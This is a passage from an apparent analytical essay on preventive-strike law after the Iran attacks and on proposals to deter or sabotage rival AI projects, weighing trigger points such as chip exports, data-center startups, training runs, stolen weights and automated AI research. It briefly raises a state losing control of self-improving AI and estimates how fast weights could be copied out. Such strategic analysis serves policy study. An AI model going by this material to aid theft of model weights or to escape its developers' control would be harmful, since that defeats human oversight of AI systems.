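| The rival intends to attack | Threats, but no known plan | Decades of threats; Israel and the United States disagreed about any order to build a bomb | The same threats; no known order |
| It will be able to attack | At least a year away, perhaps more than ten | Perhaps months after an order | No sign of renewed enrichment |
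| No later chance to prevent it | Raid still possible, with worse fallout | Talks due on 15 June | Talks due the following week |

### Objections and replies

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made the most direct criticism of the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He compared Schmitt's analysis of Iran with Schmitt's 2022 analysis of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the Ukraine analysis, Schmitt insisted that an attack is preventive and unlawful if the supposed aggressor lacks the capability to attack. In the Iran analysis, he accepted that it was enough for the state to be likely to acquire that capability in the near term. Heller objected that the test does not specify how long the near term is or how likely the acquisition has to be.

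His other worry was that the deadline depends on who is attacking. In the 2012 dispute over Fordow, for example, Israel's heaviest bombs would soon have been useless against the plant while American ones were still improving, so Israel could have argued that its window was closing while the United States could not. The rule would then favor early attacks by the state with the weaker bombs. It would also penalize a state for protecting itself, because each meter of rock that Iran put over its centrifuges would strengthen the legal case for bombing them.

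Attackers also judge these deadlines themselves, and their record is poor. In November 2011, Ehud Barak thought Israel had about nine months left. Sa'ar called June 2025 the last window, yet Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, though the first campaign had helped keep the second possible by wrecking Iran's air defenses and enrichment plants. Even so, there is little reason to accept an attacker's claim that a given week is its last chance.

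Almost any state with a stronger or faster-arming enemy could make the same argument. Egypt could have used it to justify bombing Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In February 2026 Iran faced the largest American force in the region since 2003, and the American president had threatened to use it. Under the last-window reading, Iran might have had a better claim to strike that force than the United States had to strike Iran, because the American capability already existed and the attack was only days away.

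Defenders of the test reply that waiting can leave a state unable to defend itself. A country can recover from an ordinary first strike and fight back, but a small country might not survive a few nuclear weapons. It might also get no warning, since a state with a hidden bomb need not mobilize an army. Schmitt thinks it "absurd" to require a state to take a first hit that it could have prevented. An article in JUSTICE argues that Israel was entitled to expect Iran to fire a nuclear missile as soon as it had one.

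The argument for striking at the last chance to stop a rival's bomb is strong if the rival would attack once it had one. If it would not, the defender could still prevent an attack through deterrence after that chance had passed. China, Pakistan and North Korea all alarmed their enemies before testing nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war. Israel's case against Iran therefore rests mainly on the claim that Iran's leaders could not be deterred, and the legal test sets no standard of evidence for that claim.

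Heller concedes that a rule requiring states to wait for an attack to begin may be too strict in an age of hypersonic missiles, and he has some sympathy for striking first when an attack is close in time. But he points out that an unreasonable rule can still be the law, and that changing it is up to states.

### The ongoing-war argument of 2026

American lawyers largely gave up the argument from imminence in 2026. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz described the new attack on Iran as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and wrote that any analysis of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979. Israel sent its own letter, which also invoked Article 51, according to Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026).

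State Department legal adviser Rubinstein wrote on 21 April that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". His statement appears as Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that attacks by Iran and its allied groups had started a war years before, and that the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused it. A war ends, on his account, when military operations have stopped and nobody reasonably expects them to resume. Until then, he argued, a state need not show before each operation that an attack is imminent.

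Rubinstein's main authority was a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, about fighting armed groups such as Islamic State. Rubinstein extended its principle to war between states. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) sets out a similar argument by the law professor Geoff Corn.

Critics reply that this argument confuses the law on starting a war with the law on how to fight one. Finucane notes that Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and nobody concludes that this made its 2022 invasion lawful. He also quotes the American defense secretary, who said in June 2025 that the bombing had led to a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war". A later reply on Just Security calls the ongoing conflict a "red herring", because the United States has not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack that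 would justify the war. Rubinstein answers that Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024 and sponsored many attacks on American troops.

Schmitt, who had been willing to stretch the last-window test for Israel, had already rejected most of this argument in 2025. He agreed that Israel and Iran were at war before June 2025, but thought that after a lull, and when attacking a new kind of target such as nuclear plants, a state should reassess whether force was necessary. The lull before February 2026 had lasted eight months.

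If Rubinstein is right, the law has almost no bearing on the timing of an attack, and the attacker can pick any convenient day until peace is stable. That fits how the two governments chose the date in 2026. It would also leave Iran free to choose its own day, if Iran had a valid claim of self-defense. In a footnote, Rubinstein kept the older argument that the "last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from a hostile regime's nuclear attack comes before the regime has the weapon.

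### How states voted and spoke

Heller found that the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have endorsed the last-window test, and he added Israel because of Sa'ar's letter. He contrasted them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Their ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", and condemned the doctrine of preemptive attack. They did not name the last-window test, so Heller slightly overstates their position when he says that 120 states have explicitly rejected it, but it is hard to read their statement as allowing it.

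Reactions to the June 2025 attacks were less clear. Many Western governments responded cautiously, according to an essay on Just Security, and the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense. A government can affirm that right without saying that a particular attack was lawful. A group of international law scholars signed a petition, published by Völkerrechtsblog, that called the attacks illegal.

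The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* summarizes the Security Council's debate on the day of the 2026 attack. Israel's delegate said the operation fully complied with the Charter, while Iran's delegate dismissed the claims of preemption and imminent threat. China's delegate found it "shocking" that the attack came during negotiations, and Russia's delegate recalled the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Pakistan condemned the attacks as unwarranted. Colombia's delegate warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defense.

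The British and French delegates criticized Iran's government, and the British delegate stressed that his country had played no part. The summary does not record either of them endorsing the last-window argument. Finucane reports that Spain, and at first the United Kingdom, limited military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

The Council's resolution that March dealt with a different complaint, which Bahrain had made on behalf of the Gulf states, about Iran's missile and drone attacks on their territory (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, 2026). The resolution condemned those attacks, and 136 countries co-sponsored it, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It also affirmed a right of self-defense "in response to the deplorable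 armed attacks" by Iran (quoted in Center for Israel Education, 2026). Those attacks had already happened, so the Council could affirm the right without ruling on imminence. In 1981 the Council had condemned the state that struck first, but the United States could veto a similar resolution against itself.

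## Proposals to deter or sabotage rival AI projects, and when they would act

Some strategists expect governments to argue, as they have about nuclear weapons programs, that they must attack a rival's AI project before it is too late. The first state to build AI far more capable than people might gain an advantage that its rivals could never reverse. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack before it happened.

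Burdette and Demelash examined this danger for RAND, a US research institute, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. In the worked example, the shift in power corresponds roughly to L, how well the measures work to the length of the delay, and their cost to K.

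Burdette and Demelash judge an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to have it will stay ahead. Leaders have less reason to attack if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind can expect to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that the better government advisers explain how powerful AI may become, the more reason they give a leader to attack.

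Some analysts doubt the advantage would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, partly because states can disconnect the systems that control those weapons from outside networks.

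### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is modeled on nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The United States and China would each make this threat against the other.

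A state might begin its sabotage with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to discuss their limits with each other, accept inspections and build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

The trigger for severe sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects a recursion to last months, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. A lead of a few months matters little in ordinary competition, but a state whose AI improves itself might pull far ahead before anyone could respond. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its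 allies and its enemies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with member countries willing to bomb a data center that broke it. The trigger would be a violation of the moratorium, so an attacker would not have to judge how close the project was to superintelligence.

The closest nuclear comparison in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the Center for AI Safety's reply to critics, is the American campaign against Iran's program. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defense, because rivals would see a state with sole control of a superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. This stretches the meaning of "imminent" at least as far as Israel did in 2025. Iran is also an awkward example of a clear trigger, since the attackers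 chose their dates more by opportunity than by any step in the nuclear program.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They expect states to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, and they propose measures to make the sabotage less chaotic.

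### Whether a rival would notice in time

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that fully automated research is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies already use AI to write software, which Hendrycks and colleagues would permit, and the same systems could soon be doing the research. MIRI describes the "breakout" distance from the permitted use to a decisive advantage as extremely short. Most of the work toward that advantage would already be done, as most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done once it is enriched to 60%.

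Estimates of how long a recursion would last differ widely. The MIRI essay warns that one might finish too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who take this to mean days or weeks, reply that most projections predict it would last months to years. IAPS considers months to years enough time for China to notice and respond, but says an unexpected jump in capability could take China by surprise.

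Israel took six months to bomb Syria's reactor after getting photographs of its interior, and the reactor could not move or copy itself, as an AI might. A government facing a recursion of a few months would need to prepare its sabotage beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would be ready, because spy agencies and military hackers routinely prepare such operations against rivals.

It would also need to know that the recursion had begun. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, that rivals would watch the wrong things. Outsiders can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms can matter as much and leave fewer signs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built for much less than American ones, and senior US policymakers said they were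 surprised. Research is also spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, and a government would have to watch all of them.

Arnold worries about two opposite mistakes. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or it might overlook a new design and do nothing. Some invented numbers show how often a careful government could be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that spies report one 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it is not. After a report, the probability of a real recursion is

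0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.25.

The attacker in the worked example strikes once the chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage within the year passes 2.5%. If a recursion were certain to give the rival that advantage, the attacker would strike immediately, and three times out of four it would hit a project that had not begun one. A separate report a month later would raise the probability that a recursion had begun to about 84%, so waiting would help a great deal, provided the recursion lasted longer than a month.

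An attacker that feared heavy retaliation might instead never act. In the worked example, waiting is always better for the attacker if a strike would harm it as much as the rival's success would. A war between two nuclear powers could be that harmful, in which case no intelligence report would justify a strike.

Arnold adds that each side might attack early because it expected the other to. If Washington thought Beijing would strike on suspicion, it would have a reason to strike first, and Beijing could reason the same way.

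### Progress without a date

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment to watch for. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. A new drug or weapon would still need testing and manufacture, so no single advance would give one side complete control. He writes that Chinese experts, by most accounts, do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. He accepts that this could change if leaders came to believe in a sudden threshold, whether or not one existed.

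MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about the trigger, though it is much more pessimistic about AI. Models become more helpful to AI researchers gradually, so a state could move toward fully automating the research in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. A finished model can also gain abilities when engineers improve the tools around it.

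CNAS acknowledged in August 2026 that AGI's arrival might not be a discrete or observable event, but it still advised Washington to run an exercise on "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would be a useful test of the idea of intervening, because officials would have to say what evidence they would act on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison is only partly useful, because a government would know at once if its power grid failed but would have difficulty learning that a recursion had happened.

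Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections, which would let rivals check each other's data centers and could allow them to agree on earlier limits that leave more time to react. MIRI finds the argument circular because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets it can see, including ones unrelated to AI, but MIRI notes that others would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

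MIRI would have states act much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centers. These activities are easier to see and stop. But states would then be threatening force over things with many harmless uses, years before any danger, and would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Sarah Kreps, who worked with Fuhrmann on the statistical study of nuclear strikes, argues the reverse in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), saying that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Shortening the uncertain period before AGI might help if that period is the dangerous one, but it would also leave less time to correct a misjudgment.

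### How much time sabotage would gain

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without ending it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Physical attacks would have to hit many sites, and Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

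Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more vulnerable. Iran buried its centrifuges at Fordow, but frontier AI needs billions of dollars of equipment in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. AI labs guard their secrets poorly, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Much of this disagreement is about how concentrated the work is, which can change as companies build data centers.

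In the earlier calculation for repeated strikes, each strike had to gain about 2.1 years to be worthwhile. If leaders put the loss from a rival's superintelligence at 1,000 instead of 100, a gain of ten weeks would be enough. If they also expected a loss of 500 instead of 20 from each strike, because the rival is a nuclear power, each would have to gain about 6.6 years. The formula leaves out that the attacker may use the delay to catch up with or overtake the rival, a benefit that matters more in AI than in the nuclear cases.

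Threatening only to delay an AI project may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. MIRI concludes that a strong enough threat would have to extend beyond AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

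Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a determined rival. Protecting a project takes money and effort away from research, and a state that keeps going despite warnings reveals its intentions. They also say that many critics are describing the dangers of the race itself. This second point is fair about the temptation to attack, which would exist even without *Superintelligence Strategy*. It is a less convincing defense of their claim that the proposal would calm the race, because that depends on rivals seeing the trigger clearly enough to agree that someone has crossed it.

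### Models and war games

Formal models suggest that the temptation to sabotage would exist. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

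*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies whether a leading state could reassure its rival. State A is close to powerful AI and signals that it would not use the technology to dominate State B. B sees the signal but does not know whether A is really restrained. It then either starts a preventive conflict or lets A gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that B could not resist. This is another case of the commitment problem, because A is trying to show today that it will keep a promise later.

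Neither model can predict when a state would act. Root's players choose between policies, and State B has one chance to act, which is assumed to come just before A succeeds. In Bas and Coe's nuclear model, by contrast, the attacker can wait for intelligence, so the model determines when war occurs.

In Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play technology companies and states such as China and the United States, governments have attacked for vaguer reasons than a recursion. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

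The MIRI essay reports on other exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept advancing, though more slowly, and its author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes halt development. The number of games is limited and their results depend on the organizers' assumptions about how well sabotage works, so they are better evidence of how players reason than of what real attacks would achieve.

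### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

One government has already attacked data centers, though not to stop an AI project. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, Amazon confirmed the next day (Fortune, 2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 of Amazon's cloud services were down.

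Amazon divides each region into zones that can take over from one another. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers had planned for the loss of only one zone, so many of their backups failed. The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

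Iran's reasons for the strikes are less certain than the damage. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), a brief and weakly sourced account, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because of its work for the US military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but does not report whether the attacks affected the military's operations. The Guard's reported reason applies only to the Bahrain site, where the drone landed beside the building.

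Amazon warned of a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Services were still disrupted on 11 March, ten days after the attack. On 24 March Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after more drone activity and said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data center, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

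The attacks are good evidence that drones can disable large commercial data centers for more than a week, and that some of the work can be moved elsewhere. They provide little evidence of how long an attack would stop a laboratory from training an advanced model, since the reported losses were ordinary online services. The timing of the attacks depended on the war, not on any AI program reaching a particular stage.

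An American or Chinese attack could also come during a war that began for another reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In 1964, American officials kept open the option of bombing China's nuclear sites if the two countries were already at war for other reasons, and a government could treat data centers the same way.

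### Protecting the targets

Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading the work over hardened data centers with spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes greater resilience, and Mazarr adds concealment and active defenses. A rival has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little, and fewer false alarms would end in war.

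Protection takes time to build, however, and a rival might strike before it is complete, as Barak wanted to do at Fordow. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became too secure for hackers and saboteurs to disrupt, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

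Mazarr proposes pairing protection with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. Mazarr concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

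## Candidate last-chance moments in AI projects

Israel could treat the start of Iraq's reactor as a deadline because operators start a reactor on a particular day, outsiders could estimate that day to within about two months, and a strike afterward risked far more harm than one a week earlier. Begin also assumed that a running reactor would lead to an Iraqi bomb, which was much less certain.

A moment in an AI project would work as the same kind of deadline if it met four tests:

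- It is a single event.
- Outsiders can date it in advance.
- A strike afterward would do much more harm, or achieve much less.
- The step leads to the capability that the rival fears.

In the worked example, an attacker should strike early if it expects the harm from a strike to grow by more than about 11% in a year. A slow rise can therefore make an early strike attractive, but only a sudden rise gives a reason to strike by a particular date.

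### Chips and data centers

An advanced AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by late 2025 chipmakers had delivered computing power equal to that of about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The chips arrive in many shipments over several years, so no single delivery stands out.

A large export license would come closest to a last-chance moment. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sent China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is roughly one H100-equivalent, so the chips would have about 37 times the present capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Washington would know the date of the sale because it would have to approve it, but it could also refuse,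 which would do far less harm than bombing the chips later.

After delivery, the buyer can install the chips in many places. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers. A strike would then be harder to plan, as with a protection deadline. But chips alone do not produce a dangerous model, and smuggling would not close the gap quickly. Epoch AI found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as China's own factories would supply to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

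Switching on a large data center looks more like starting a reactor, and outsiders can date it well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the campus from satellite images, company statements and local announcements. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was running by 11 June 2025, partly because an image showed the colored streaks that cooling fans leave when they are turning. They expect another building to start around 22 December 2026 and a further one in February 2028.

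These forecasts have wide margins of error. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, and its estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Israel's estimate of when Osirak would start operating was no better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help governments verify future agreements on AI.

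The date is the only resemblance. Horinger started up in stages, from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 87 in May 2026 and 170 in August. A strike the day after a building starts would do little more harm than one the day before, and it might achieve more. When Horinger's latest building began operating, Epoch AI's estimate of the money invested there rose from $3.3 billion to $6.4 billion. An attacker who wanted to delay the project would do better to wait until the owners had installed their servers, whereas Begin had to strike before the fuel went in.

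No single site is decisive either. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is 8% of the power capacity of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One developer may also use several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a user of at least six, including Colossus 2.

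The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and several owners have held it. Epoch AI expects new records in October 2027, November 2027 and January 2028. A government that treated each record as its last chance would face a new deadline every few months.

### The start of a training run

Developers train a model on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The training run has a definite start, but the buildings where it happens were probably already busy with other computing. Anthropic has conceded that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.

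A rough calculation shows how much warning a rival might have even if it noticed. Suppose that a run takes 10^27 arithmetic operations, a plausible size for an advanced model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and developers might achieve a third of that in practice. All of Colossus 2 would then need

10^27 / (1.475 million × 10^15 × 1/3) ≈ 2 million seconds,

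or about 24 days. Horinger, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, would need about 14 months. Israel took six months to bomb al-Kibar after seeing the photographs, which would be fast enough for the slower run and much too slow for the faster one.

In either case, the deadline, if there is one, would come when the model is finished, not when the run starts. A strike on the last day of the run would waste more work than one on the first, unless the developers had saved a version elsewhere, and it would do about the same harm to people nearby.

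*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a threat of sabotage needs red lines that rivals can monitor, that everyone understands and that relate to the feared activity. One example it gives is training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill at cyberattacks. But developers learn whether a model has that skill by testing it during or after training, so a rival that saw the run begin would know its size but not whether it would cross the line. The paper also notes that very large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, so a run could be a good target even without a clear deadline for striking it.

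### Finished weights, theft and open release

The best candidate for a protection deadline is the moment training produces the model weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. Until then, destroying the computers delays the model. Afterward, the developer can keep copies in many places, and an attacker could not be sure of reaching all of them by bombing.

Copying a model's weights can take minutes. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights the company published, consists of 671 billion numbers, called parameters. At about one byte each, they make a file of about 671 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send anywhere in about nine minutes. Iran, by contrast, had to move its uranium in cylinders that satellites or inspectors might notice, and each cylinder it moved left one fewer at the original site.

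A copy of a model needs chips to run, but only a few. Eight H200s fit in one server and have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of R1's size. At that rate, 81,000 H200s could run about 10,000 copies at once. Once the weights are out, it is too late for a strike to stop a few people from misusing one copy. Bombing data centers would still help if the attacker fears thousands of copies doing research, since the owner could not quickly replace the data centers.

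Outsiders would have trouble learning when the weights were finished, because a developer may use a model privately for months before releasing it. Developers also finish models too often for each one to be a last chance. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). A rival would have to know in advance which model would give its owner a decisive advantage. Because developers save copies of the weights throughout training, the rival's chance of destroying every copy also shrinks before the run ends.

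If thieves take the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies. A company may announce an open release beforehand, but a theft gives no warning. Either event would make a strike on the original project less useful, but could also reduce the reason for one. A state that fears a rival's monopoly on powerful AI has less to fear once it holds the same model, and it may prefer stealing the weights to bombing the laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a system of mutual sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep weights from terrorists and other private groups, yet open enough for rival governments to see their progress and disrupt them.

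The theft of an AI model has no equivalent in the nuclear cases. The thief can start using the model the same day on rented computers, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### AI systems doing AI research

The trigger proposed under mutual assured AI malfunction, AI systems taking over AI research, would resemble a completion deadline.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how far AI has automated AI research and development inside the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result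 on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude did the grading and may have made errors that a human panel would not, but the rise is too large for such errors alone to explain.

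A rising share like this does not mark any particular date as a last chance. Two simple curves fit Anthropic's two figures equally well if February's share is taken as exactly 1%. On a straight line, the share rises by about 4.2 percentage points a month and reaches 90% in late November 2027. On an S-curve, where adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, it reaches 90% around the end of January 2027, ten months earlier.

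The speed of progress matters more to a rival than the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for speed, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, defines in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

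People with good information disagreed about whether the company had crossed that line:

- In August, Anthropic's public report said AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version was less sure, and METR calculated from one of its indicators a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, thought it already had.
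- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early warning threshold, while agreeing that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A speedup of 2.9 might alarm any government, but one of 1.1 would give it little reason to respond.

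Foreign intelligence officers would normally have less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The evidence a rival would need to date the milestone is thus what a company has the strongest commercial reason to hide. Public tests of AI models do not fill the gap because, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development.

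Google's statements were also hard to interpret. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve AI was a major factor in the quality and pace of its recent releases. Faisal notes that he did not claim the process ran without people. Both statements could be true if the change came late in the year or if the October measure missed it. A foreign government reading them would not know whether the milestone was years away or had already been reached.

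Like Mazarr, Naam (2026) expects gradual progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he questions the common belief among AI researchers that self-improving AI will suddenly take off.

A strike also would not suddenly become more harmful on the day AI began doing more than half of the research. The data centers would still be in the same places and just as easy to hit. The danger to the attacker would come later, if the rival turned its research into better weapons or defenses.

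### Dispersal and hardening of computing sites

Barak's argument about Fordow has a direct equivalent in AI. A state could put its computers underground or spread them across so many sites that an attacker could not destroy enough of them. After that, a strike would achieve much less, and satellite images might show the construction.

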